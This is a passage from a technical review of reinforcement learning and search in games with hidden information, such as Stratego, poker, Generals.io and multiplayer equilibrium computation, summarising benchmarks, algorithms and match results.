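MMD's three terms have counterparts in ordinary PPO, which also maximises expected reward and limits the size of each update. Most versions add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. With n actions, entropy equals log n − KL(π, uniform), so this bonus is the same as MMD's penalty with a uniform reference.

PPO limits its updates by clipping, while MMD uses a KL term, so the match is not exact. Rudolph and colleagues think this difference matters when a small game requires high precision, but are less sure that it matters for neural networks. They proposed that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, well-tuned policy gradients of this kind would do at least as well as deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

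PPO had mostly appeared in earlier work as a weak baseline, and the paper suggests why those comparisons may have been unfair. Researchers who expected PPO to fail had little incentive to tune it. Many tuned by head-to-head results, which can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. MMD also works well with a larger entropy bonus than is usual in single-player problems, so researchers may never have tried suitable values for PPO.

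To test the hypothesis, the team needed games small enough to compute exploitability exactly but large enough that a network must generalise. They wrote fast best-response programs for five such games. The programs each take roughly 30 to 90 seconds to evaluate a policy.

| Game | What is hidden | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | The other player's dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
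| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | The other player's moves | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | The other player's moves | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | The other player's moves | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | The other player's moves | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell loses the turn, while in the ordinary versions the player tries again.

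The seven algorithms were NFSP (fictitious play), PSRO (double oracle), ESCHER (CFR), R-NaD, and three generic policy gradient methods, MMD, PPO and PPG (a PPO variant). The researchers tried 50 settings for each pairing of game and algorithm, with three random seeds per setting, which took 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each pairing with ten new seeds each, to guard against choosing a setting that had merely been lucky. These 1,750 reruns brought the total to 7,000, and each run lasted 10 million steps.

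The generic policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO mostly performed poorly, though in Dark Hex several of its settings found an exact equilibrium on some seeds but not others. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched the policy gradient methods in a few cases. Head-to-head matches produced similar results.

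Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established the hypothesis as true. Four of their five games are much alike, and they do not expect the same ranking in every game. They tested only one algorithm from each older family, though dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Better settings may exist outside the range they searched, and preliminary runs suggested all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps. The team itself tuned the methods it expected to lose, and one member, Sokota, had led the work on MMD. All three policy gradients started from the entropy bonus that had worked for MMD, which probably helped them. Because the team published the code and the results of every run, others can check whether different choices change the outcome.

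I think the result is good evidence that a developer should try a tuned policy gradient before building a population, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular policy. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) points out that no general theorem shows that PPO converges when the policy is a neural network.

### Noise in the advantage

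PPO can only be as good as its advantage estimates. It usually computes them by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the critic's error at each move:

δ = reward + V(next state) − V(current state)

The estimated advantage of a move is its own δ, plus λ times the next δ, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on. With λ = 0, the estimate relies on the value the critic assigns to the next position, and with λ = 1, it relies on the game's final result.

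Fan and Farina show that this estimate stays noisy in self-play even if the critic is perfect. Suppose the first player in matching pennies secretly chooses heads, and the second player then chooses at random, as the equilibrium requires. The game is worth 0 before and after the first player's move, so the true advantage of heads is 0. But the game ends in +1 or −1, and with λ = 1, GAE credits that whole result to the choice of heads. If the second player could see the coin, the reply would be certain and this noise would disappear. The noise also mostly fades in single-player problems as the policy becomes more deterministic. In a game with hidden information, the noise persists because good players keep randomising.

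Their remedy, Q-boosting, uses a critic that estimates a value Q for each action. The error at each move becomes

δ⁺ = reward + V(next state) − Q(current state, action taken)

where V is the average of Q over the policy's action probabilities. The estimated advantage is Q − V for the move in question, plus the weighted sum of these errors from that move onwards. In matching pennies, a perfect critic already knows what the second player's actual choice is worth, so every error is zero and the estimate is exactly 0. An imperfect critic adds errors of its own, and the proof that Q-boosting is more accurate than GAE holds only if the critic is accurate enough. The critic also sees both players' hidden information during training, while the policy never does.

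Fan and Farina added this estimator to PPO and tested it on Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games. It reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with each of four tuned policy-gradient baselines and used about 5% more computation. Those baselines had already beaten the results Rudolph and colleagues reported, which suggests that policy gradients can do better than they did in the 7,000 runs.

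In larger games, the evidence comes from matches against other programs. The agent beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, over 100,000 deals. Against Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Fan and Farina say this isn't a decisive win, though their agent used no search and could choose its bet sizes freely.

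### Starting from the middle of a game

A policy gradient method also has nothing to learn from until the agent succeeds by chance. In a long video game, an untrained agent may never reach the decisions that matter. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) starts some training games from positions recorded in games played by people. Those players need to be competent at the controls, but their strategy can be poor.

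The researchers tested this on Kuhn poker and on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, after making both much harder to play. To choose an action, the agent had to walk across a grid to the right square in exactly 10 or 20 moves, and a single wrong step meant forfeiting. Since the walking doesn't affect the strategy, the researchers could still compute exact exploitability. The recorded positions came from 1,000 games by a scripted player that walked perfectly and chose its cards at random. In Goofspiel with 20-move walks, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful and its exploitability stayed at about 6, while exploitability kept falling with training from recorded positions.

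With hidden information, this shortcut causes a problem that it wouldn't cause in chess. In Kuhn's game, an opener who holds the middle card and faces a bet should expect a bluff one time in four. If the recorded responders bet at random, half of the bets in the starting positions are bluffs. Calling then breaks even and looks much better than folding, so the agent would learn to respond to the wrong bluffing rate.

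Lanier and colleagues saw little sign of this distortion in Kuhn poker or Goofspiel. They had to construct a game to produce it, and in that game the exploitability of an agent trained only from recorded positions never fell below 0.7, even without any walking. Their fix is to start half of the games from the true beginning and tell the network which kind of game it is in. The network can share skills between the two kinds, and in use it always receives the signal for a normal game. This removed most of the distortion in the constructed game, but they have not yet tried it in a full-size one.

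### The Generals.io agent

The largest recent test of plain self-play is the agent that Straka and colleagues built for Generals.io. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and tries to capture the other's. Players grow their armies by holding territory, and both move simultaneously every half-second. They see only the cells next to their own, but a scoreboard shows each side's total army and land.

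According to Straka's own account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), an earlier agent for the game needed several aids. It was first trained to imitate human games. Self-play then made it extremely aggressive, and players who knew how to defend could beat it. It reached the top 25 with the help of a small pool of past opponents and extra rewards for holding more land, army and castles than the opponent.

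The new agent dropped all of these. It started from random play, trained only against its current self, and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and no other reward. A random player would almost never find the enemy general, so the developers first placed the two generals a few cells apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. Training took seven days on four GPUs, with a simulator that can run over 40 million turns per second on one GPU.

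Two additions that took little computation helped. First, the developers deployed a network whose parameters were a moving average over roughly the last thousand iterations, rather than the latest network. The averaged network was stronger in every comparison after the first few thousand iterations, by a mean of 65 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) and by 32 at the end. The theorems about average play don't cover this method, because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging policies. Second, they trained on only the 25% of moves whose estimated advantage was furthest from zero. Many of the discarded moves came from games that were already decided. This filtering roughly halved the time per iteration and made little difference to how much the network learned from a given number of simulated turns.

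Removing the extra rewards made agents weaker in a comparison on smaller boards with four pairs of runs. Agents without the rewards trailed those with them by about 150 Elo after one day of training and by about 90 after two. Straka and colleagues suspect that the gap would keep narrowing, but they did not run the comparison long enough to find out.

From April to June 2026, a fixed copy of the agent played on the public ladder. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 70% of its games against opponents rated 100 or more. Its records against the two top-rated humans were 189–67 and 32–18, including a few games up to September. The researchers also recalculated all players' ratings from about 174,000 games, and the agent came first under every method they tried. Its lead was statistically secure under most of these methods, but under an Elo setting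 that counts only each player's most recent games, there was a 25% chance that another player was at least as good.

These are strong results against people in ordinary play, one of whom had 256 games to look for a weakness. But neither the paper nor Straka's account reports any attempt to train an opponent against the fixed agent, so its exploitability is unknown. The Pokémon agent's weakness was also unknown until researchers trained an opponent against it.

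## Beliefs and search during play

DeepNash and the Generals.io agent choose each move directly from a network. Programs for chess and Go also search, computing ahead from the current position before each move. They can treat that position as a new, smaller game because the best move doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In games with hidden information, the best move can depend on the earlier moves, and even on what would have happened if a player had chosen differently.

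*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a coin game. The coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin, which gains 0.5 if it's heads and loses 0.5 if it's tails. Otherwise player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it's wrong.

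Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability p. Letting player 2 guess then earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2p with heads and 2p − 1 with tails. Since player 1 takes the better option each time, the average pay-off is

½ × max(0.5, 1 − 2p) + ½ × max(−0.5, 2p − 1) = |p − 0.25|

Player 2 should therefore guess heads 25% of the time, which limits player 1 to an average of 0 a round. Always guessing heads lets player 1 average 0.75, and guessing at random allows 0.25. If the two sale prices swap, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, although nothing in the guessing stage has changed.

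Knowing how player 1 behaves doesn't solve the problem either. A player's belief assigns a probability to each of the states the player can't tell apart. In every equilibrium of this game, player 1 keeps the coin equally often with heads and with tails, so player 2's correct belief is 50% heads, and every guess has the same expected payoff. Player 2 needs the 25% only because any other number would give player 1 a reason to change strategy.

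### Safe and unsafe subgame solving

Poker programs usually start from a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game that the developers compute in advance. A subgame is the part of the game that can follow from a given public situation, such as a sequence of bets and face-up cards. Subgame solving computes a better strategy for the current subgame during play and keeps the blueprint everywhere else. Subgame solving is safe if the resulting strategy is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the blueprint, and unsafe otherwise.

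The obvious method is unsafe. It assumes both players have followed the blueprint so far, works out the resulting belief, and solves the subgame for that belief. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has player 1 keep the coin 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails. It has player 2 guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeit, which gives player 1 a win. Under the unsafe method, player 2 infers from the blueprint that a kept coin is heads 60% of the time, and so always guesses heads. Player 1 can exploit this by selling the coin when it is heads and keeping it when it is tails.

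A gadget game prevents this by letting the opponent choose, before the subgame starts, whether to enter it or leave with a fixed pay-off. This pay-off depends on the opponent's private information and equals what its best response to the blueprint would earn in the subgame with that information. In the coin game, the exit pay-offs are 0 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If player 2 always guessed heads, the opponent would leave with heads and enter with tails. To make entering no better than leaving in both cases, player 2 must guess heads with a probability p that satisfies 1 − 2p ≤ 0 and 2p − 1 ≤ 0.5, so p can be anything from 50% to 75%.

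| Player 2's strategy | Guesses heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (and forfeits 25%) | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Gadget game, exit pay-offs from the blueprint | 50–75% | 0.25–0.50 |
| Gadget game, exit pay-offs from the equilibrium | 25% | 0 |

The guarantee in the third row is weak because the result, though never worse than the blueprint, may be no better. The last row requires exit pay-offs that nobody knows before solving the game. If they are estimated, safety depends on how accurate the estimates are. Brown and Sandholm found that even a poor blueprint can provide good estimates. In a shortened form of hold'em, a blueprint computed on 0.02% of the full game lost up to 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one seat, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 thousandths, close to the true 37.

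They then measured exploitability in poker games small enough to calculate it exactly. The blueprints grouped similar hands into buckets, and more buckets made a finer blueprint. The last column combines estimated exit pay-offs with an allowance for errors in those estimates and for better options the opponent passed up earlier. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Game and blueprint | Blueprint alone | Unsafe | Basic gadget | Gadget with estimates |
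|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flop hold'em, 200 buckets | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 49.3 |
| Flop hold'em, 30,000 buckets | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| Turn hold'em, 20,000 buckets | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did better than the basic gadget in two of these cases, but in the other it made the blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A developer who had tested it only on the coarse blueprint would have seen no sign of this risk.

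### DeepStack and Libratus

Two programs brought this kind of search to full-size no-limit hold'em in 2017. Players in this game may bet almost any amount, but a blueprint covers only a few bet sizes. Earlier programs rounded any other bet to the nearest size in the blueprint, and opponents could heavily exploit this rounding. A program can avoid rounding by solving a new subgame that includes the actual bet, and it can repeat this whenever an opponent makes another bet the blueprint doesn't cover.

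DeepStack went furthest and stored no complete strategy. At every decision, it solved the next few moves afresh and used a neural network to estimate the value of what came after. Between decisions, it kept only the probability that it would hold each hand and the value that the opponent could secure with each hand. Schmid, who helped develop it, calls this continual re-solving. DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em.

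Brown and Sandholm's Libratus used a blueprint early in each hand and safe subgame solving later. It defeated some of the best specialists in the two-player game over a match of several weeks. During the day, the professionals probed it with unusual bet sizes. Overnight, the program computed responses to the sizes they had used most and added them to its blueprint. This was a sensible defence, but it means the match did not test one fixed policy, since a weakness the players found one day could be gone the next.

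Both programs had to track every hand a player could hold, which is manageable in hold'em because there are only 1,326. In Stratego, each side can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind (2022) considered search too hard to scale to the game, so DeepNash did not use it. One way to reduce the work is to consider only the possible states that fit what the searching player has seen, rather than all those that fit the public information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used this kind of search in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

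### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

Ataraxos samples possible hidden states instead of listing them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The paper was first released in November 2025 as *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, and it appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

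The system has three networks. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. The move network gives a probability for each legal move and predicts whether the game will end in a win, loss or draw. These two learned together from random play, since the setups supplied the starting positions and the game results trained both networks. The belief network then learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. It was trained on self-play games of the finished networks, in which the true positions of all pieces are available.

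Training used a policy gradient with a penalty for departing from a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its moves at random. The penalty fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 iterations, and the learning rate also fell. Sokota and colleagues found that the policy stayed weak if the penalty fell too slowly. If it fell too quickly, the policy improved fast at first but lost most of its randomness, after which it learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

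The two playing networks trained for a week on 16 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, and the belief network trained for four days on four H100s. The researchers put the total training cost at under $8,000 at 2025 prices. DeepNash trained on about 30 times as many games, and they estimate that its training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

### One more update before each move

During play, Ataraxos takes its setup directly from the setup network but searches before every move:

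1. The belief network samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. The program tries each legal move in each sampled arrangement and lets the move network play both sides for another 39 moves. This makes about 1,000 simulated continuations, called rollouts.
3. It averages the move network's predicted results at the ends of the rollouts, which gives a value q for each legal move.
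4. It updates the policy once, for this decision only, and draws its move from the result.

The update is a step of magnetic mirror descent, the rule with two penalties from training in self-play:

π_search ∝ [exp(q) × ρ^α × π^β]^(1/(α + β))

Here π is the move network's policy, ρ is the reference policy, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. Suppose two moves are equally likely under ρ, and the network gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If search gives the second move a value 0.02 higher than the first, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, the second move's probability rises from 30% to about 53%. If the difference is 0.1, it rises to about 98%. So search can override the network's probabilities, but a small difference in value, which may just be noise, only shifts them.

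The whole procedure takes about 1.3 seconds per move on one H100. It raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218 in the researchers' tests. Shorter or fewer rollouts reduced the gain.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and ranked first for more than 600 weeks. In July 2025, he played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, with time between games to prepare. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could repeat any trick that worked. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

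If the 16 decisive games had been independent coin tosses, Ataraxos would do at least this well in about one series in 3,900. Sokota and colleagues point out that the games weren't independent, because Niemeijer was learning as he played. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

This is stronger evidence than DeepNash's 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon in 2022. By then, most strong players had left the site, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including one to Niemeijer. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

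The design of the match gave one excellent player the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses, but twenty games is a short search. Sokota and colleagues report no attempt to train an opponent against Ataraxos. The match shows that Ataraxos is far better than the best humans in ordinary play, but its exploitability is unknown.

### Barrage, Hanabi and dou dizhu

In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the researchers compared the network with and without search against the same player. Without search, Ataraxos won 50-game series against the players ranked third and fourth in the world, by 36–12 and 29–17, with the other games drawn. It beat Niemeijer, who ranked first, by only 26–21 with three draws. With search, it beat him 31–14 with five draws, even though he had spent 50 games getting to know its setups and style.

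Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. A perfect score is 25. With five players, Ataraxos reached it in 27% of games without search and 58% when all five players searched. With two players, the figure rose from 70% to 78%. All players were copies of the same agent, so they shared the same conventions and the belief network modeled their behavior correctly.

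The version for dou dizhu, the Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.199 points a deal with search and 0.152 without it.

### When the opponent plays differently

The belief network learned only from self-play, so its model is wrong for any opponent other than a copy of Ataraxos. Its samples show where Ataraxos would probably have each piece if it were in the opponent's place. Experienced players noticed that Ataraxos puts its flag in a back corner, and its strongest pieces near the front, more often than people do. The belief network will presumably sample such setups too often when the opponent is human. The opponent also plays like Ataraxos in the rollouts, because the move network chooses the moves for both sides.

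Sokota and colleagues do this deliberately. The search values approximate what each move is worth in self-play, regardless of the actual opponent, and the extra update is meant to continue self-play training. This is a reasonable aim if the network is close to equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy holds up against any opponent. But if the network has habits, search will find moves that beat those habits, and these moves may fail against an opponent who doesn't share them.

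When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the searched policy close to the network, the rating fell to 1733, which is 362 points below the network without search. They attribute this to the search overfitting to quirks of the move network. Replacing the learned beliefs with ones that assume a random opponent lowered the rating much less, to 2148, which is still higher than without search. The penalty therefore mattered more than accurate beliefs, at least against the opponents in these tests.

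### Training at test time

Search can gain only so much from a single update, so researchers have tried continuing to train the network from the current position. This *test-time reinforcement learning* raises the same problem as the coin game. *Safe Test-Time Reinforcement learning for Imperfect Information Games*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that policy-gradient methods that converge to equilibrium when trained on the whole game can produce highly exploitable strategies when trained only from the current position. Adding a gadget game prevented this.

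Continued training against even a good blueprint can produce an exploitable policy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the blueprint plays paper slightly too often, the policy being trained shifts towards scissors because nothing in the training penalizes the change. A real opponent can then exploit that policy by playing rock.

Writing out the gadget game would be impossible in a large game, so *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) trains a small temporary network to make the opponent's choice between entering and leaving. The main network then learns from each simulated game in proportion to the probability that the opponent would enter. The pay-off for leaving is the value network's estimate under the blueprint, so the guarantee is only approximate. The belief model that samples the starting states has to leave out the opponent's earlier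 choices, because the gadget lets the opponent revise them.

They also examined a simpler protection, which is to keep the reference policy fixed at the blueprint during the extra training. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, the largest pay-off is R and the penalty's strength is α, they prove that the exploitability after training is at most

ε + R × √(4ε/α)

This limit is loose. With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and α = 0.1, it allows an exploitability of 0.64. It also applies to training on the whole game, and the exploitability of a policy changed only in some subgames can exceed it.

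In practice, the fixed reference did better than the limit suggests. In two one-move games with a blueprint close to equilibrium, it kept the policy near the equilibrium, while a moving reference let the policy drift to an exploitable best response. With the gadget, exploitability rose while the temporary network was learning, then settled slightly above the blueprint's. In three small games with several moves, every method improved weak blueprints, and the gadget improved them most. But the gadget made the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc poker slightly worse, probably because of noise and too little training time. More computation during play can therefore harm a policy that is already close to equilibrium.

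In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues could compare the methods only by playing matches. Some agents with search won over 80% of their Battleship games against an agent without search, and all the methods did better than the single update that Ataraxos uses. The unsafe method often scored higher than the gadget. This doesn't make it the better choice against people who can study the agent, because a match against one opponent may not expose the errors that a gadget guards against.

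The researchers also had to restore the original network after every game, because training for one position changed the policy in others. A network that kept these updates would no longer be the one its developers had tested. Even with a reset, developers have to test the network together with its search, beliefs and penalty settings, since changing a single penalty lowered Ataraxos's rating by almost 500 points.

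These methods all need a simulator that can start from a sampled position, which many real settings lack. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, also from ICLR 2026, introduces an algorithm that learns a simplified model of the game from play and uses it for search in place of a simulator. The agent can then have an inaccurate model of the game's rules as well as of its opponent.

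## Games with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy limits what any opponent can win, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium the opponent has chosen. Adding a third player removes both guarantees, even if the payoffs still add up to zero.

### The odd one out

Three players each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. If one of them picks differently from the other two, that player gets 2 and the others lose 1 each. If all three agree, everyone gets 0.

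Every outcome with an odd one out is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 picks 1 and the others pick 0. If player 1 switched, their payoff would drop from 2 to 0. If player 2 switched instead, player 3 would become the odd one out and player 2 would still lose 1. The game has six equilibria of this kind, two favouring each player.

Suppose three developers solve the game separately, and each trains a policy for the equilibrium in which its own player picks 1 and the others pick 0. When the three policies play together, all of them pick 1 and get 0 instead of the 2 each developer expected. Each policy follows an equilibrium exactly, but the combination isn't an equilibrium, since any player could gain 2 by switching.

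*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the equilibrium selection problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each choose one independently will rarely end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI, where Brown worked, noted that a player can therefore lose while following an exact equilibrium policy.

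Picking at random doesn't protect a player when the other two cooperate. If all three pick at random, each averages 0, and none can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, a player who always picks 0 wins 2 a quarter of the time, gets 0 a quarter of the time and loses 1 half the time, which also averages 0. But if two players agree to pick opposite numbers, the third loses 1 every round, because whatever it picks matches one of them. If the third picks at random, each member of the pair averages 0.5.

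Neither member has a reason to break the agreement, because copying the partner's number would lower a member's average payoff from 0.5 to −0.5. The arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, so the pair needs no contract to enforce it. Therefore, no policy can guarantee more than −1 in this game, the worst possible result.

### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Nash's theorem still guarantees that an equilibrium exists in games with more than two players, but finding one becomes much harder. For two-player zero-sum games, algorithms can find one in time polynomial in the size of the game. For general-sum games and games with more players, the problem is PPAD-hard, as Ganzfried (2026) explains in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution at the end of a path of simple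 steps, though the path may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in the class.

Making the pay-offs add up to zero doesn't make a game easier to solve once there is a third player. In Nash's matching game, two players each earn 1 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. We can add a third player who makes no choices, loses 2 when the others match and gains 20 when they don't. The new game is zero-sum but has the same equilibria. Brown and Sandholm use this dummy player to show that three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games.

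The difficulty appears even in tiny games. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a four-card pack. Ganzfried reports that one exact solver solved this version in 1.1 seconds but couldn't solve the version with a five-card pack in eight hours, although each player has only 20 information states in that version.

### What regret still guarantees

Regret matching and CFR still push each player's average regret towards zero, however many players there are. The record of their joint play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the actions of all players together, from which nobody gains by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others keep following the distribution. In symbols, for every player i and every fixed action a′ᵢ,

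E[uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)]

Here a is a joint action drawn from the distribution, a₋ᵢ is the other players' part of it, and uᵢ is player i's pay-off. The players' actions can depend on each other, as they do when drivers follow a traffic light. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which every player randomises independently.

This guarantee is weak, because a player can lose every round and still have no regret. Suppose a shared coin decides which of players 1 and 2 picks 0 and which picks 1, while player 3 picks at random. Players 1 and 2 average 0.5, and either would average 0 with a fixed choice. Player 3 loses 1 every round, but no fixed choice would have done better. No player has regret, so the distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

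Averaging each player's policy separately, as CFR does with two players, loses information in this example. Each player picks 0 half the time, and three players who did so independently would each get an average payoff of 0. The two-player proof fails here because the separate averages of two opponents leave out which actions they chose together.

Brown and Sandholm mention that CFR also eliminates strictly dominated actions in all finite games. These are actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. CFR then eliminates any actions that become dominated once the first ones are gone. This rules out some blunders, but it excludes nothing in the odd-one-out game, where no action is dominated.

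### Measuring what a group can gain

In a strong Nash equilibrium, a concept from 1959, no group of players can change their actions together so that every member gains. Many games have no such equilibrium. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. No outcome is a strong Nash equilibrium, because a player who cooperates can always gain by defecting, and two players who defect can both gain by switching to cooperation together.

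Liu and colleagues therefore measure how much a group can gain, instead of requiring the gain to be zero. They define coalition exploitability as

max over groups S and joint actions a′_S of (1/|S|) × Σ over i in S of E[uᵢ(a′_S, a₋S) − uᵢ(a)]

This is the largest average gain per member that any group can achieve by deviating together while everyone else plays as before. They use the average because members could share their winnings afterwards. A single player also counts as a group. These are the values for the odd-one-out game:

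| How the three play | Pay-offs | Best gain for one player | Best average gain for a pair | Coalition exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pick 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Player 1 picks 1, the others pick 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Players 1 and 2 pick opposite numbers, player 3 picks at random | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All pick at random | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last three rows are all Nash equilibria, so a test for deviations by one player can't distinguish them. No joint strategy in this game can do better than the last row, because the pay-offs add up to zero and so at least one of the three pairs has a combined pay-off of 0 or less. That pair can always get 1 between them by picking opposite numbers, a gain of at least 0.5 each.

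In the prisoner's dilemma, Liu and colleagues found that the joint strategy with the lowest coalition exploitability has exactly one player cooperate, chosen by a fair coin flip. Each player then averages 0.5. Either player could gain 0.1 alone by always defecting, and both could gain 0.1 each by always cooperating. At the ordinary equilibrium, where both defect, neither can gain alone, but together they can gain 0.4 each. The coin-flip strategy therefore gives a single player a small incentive to deviate, but it reduces the pair's incentive from 0.4 to 0.1 each and raises their combined pay-off from 0.4 to 1.

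In experiments on the stag hunt, four standard no-regret algorithms all ended with both players hunting hare, although both would earn more by hunting stag. Two players earn 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. Against a player who chooses at random, however, hunting hare earns 0.65 on average and hunting stag earns 0.55, so learners that start from random play move towards hunting hare.

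In small games with random pay-offs, some coarse correlated equilibria had coalition exploitability close to the minimum, but none of the four algorithms came near those equilibria. Liu and colleagues then tried larger games, some with 30 players, in which each player's pay-off was the sum of random interactions with a few others. They considered only coalitions of one or two players. The coalition exploitability of the average learned strategy rose as the games got larger.

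The pay-offs were random, so we can't assume the same growth in poker or in a market. But the result is a reason to test separately for cooperating opponents, especially since programs that learn to set prices may reach high prices together without any agreement.

Minimising coalition exploitability is also hard. Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum closely is NP-hard when players can only deviate individually. Their algorithm is fast only when each player's pay-off depends on a few others and the graph of these dependencies is close to a tree. The solution also assigns correlated actions to all the players, so it needs a shared signal that everyone follows, such as a traffic light. A developer who controls only one player can't provide that signal.

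### Reducing exploitability directly

Ganzfried also considers only deviations by one player, but tries to reduce the gains from them directly. For games with more than two players, he defines exploitability as the most any single player could gain by deviating from the joint policy. It is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Unlike exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't limit how much a player can lose if the others change their policies. In the odd-one-out game, for example, exploitability is zero when everyone picks at random, but two cooperating players can take 1 per round from the third.

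His method, projected exploitability descent, repeats four steps:

1. Compute a best response for each player to the others' current policies, and note how much that player would gain.
2. Add up these gains and find a direction in which changing the policies reduces the sum.
3. Take a small step in that direction.
4. Move to the nearest set of valid policies, since the step may have produced negative probabilities or ones that don't add up to 1.

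The method reduces the sum of the gains rather than the largest gain because the sum changes more smoothly. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, using the sum lowered the final exploitability from 0.0236 to 0.0016.

Ganzfried compared the new method with fictitious play and CFR over 20,000 iterations. In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then got significantly worse, while fictitious play improved quickly but kept oscillating. The new method started slowly and improved almost steadily. In the six-card game, both older methods did better than the new one throughout. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then refining the best policies it had produced with the new method, which brought exploitability well below 0.0001.

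A developer can therefore get very close to an equilibrium in a game that no known exact solver can handle, and can verify the result by computing best responses. But each player in the six-card game has only 24 information states, and Ganzfried notes that three-player Leduc poker is already too large for the method's representation. The method is also not guaranteed to work in other games, because descent can get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse.

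### Pluribus

Most programs for larger multiplayer games rely on methods that have guarantees only with two players. The best known is Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. They aimed to beat elite humans consistently rather than to find an equilibrium, because it was unclear that playing an equilibrium would be wise.

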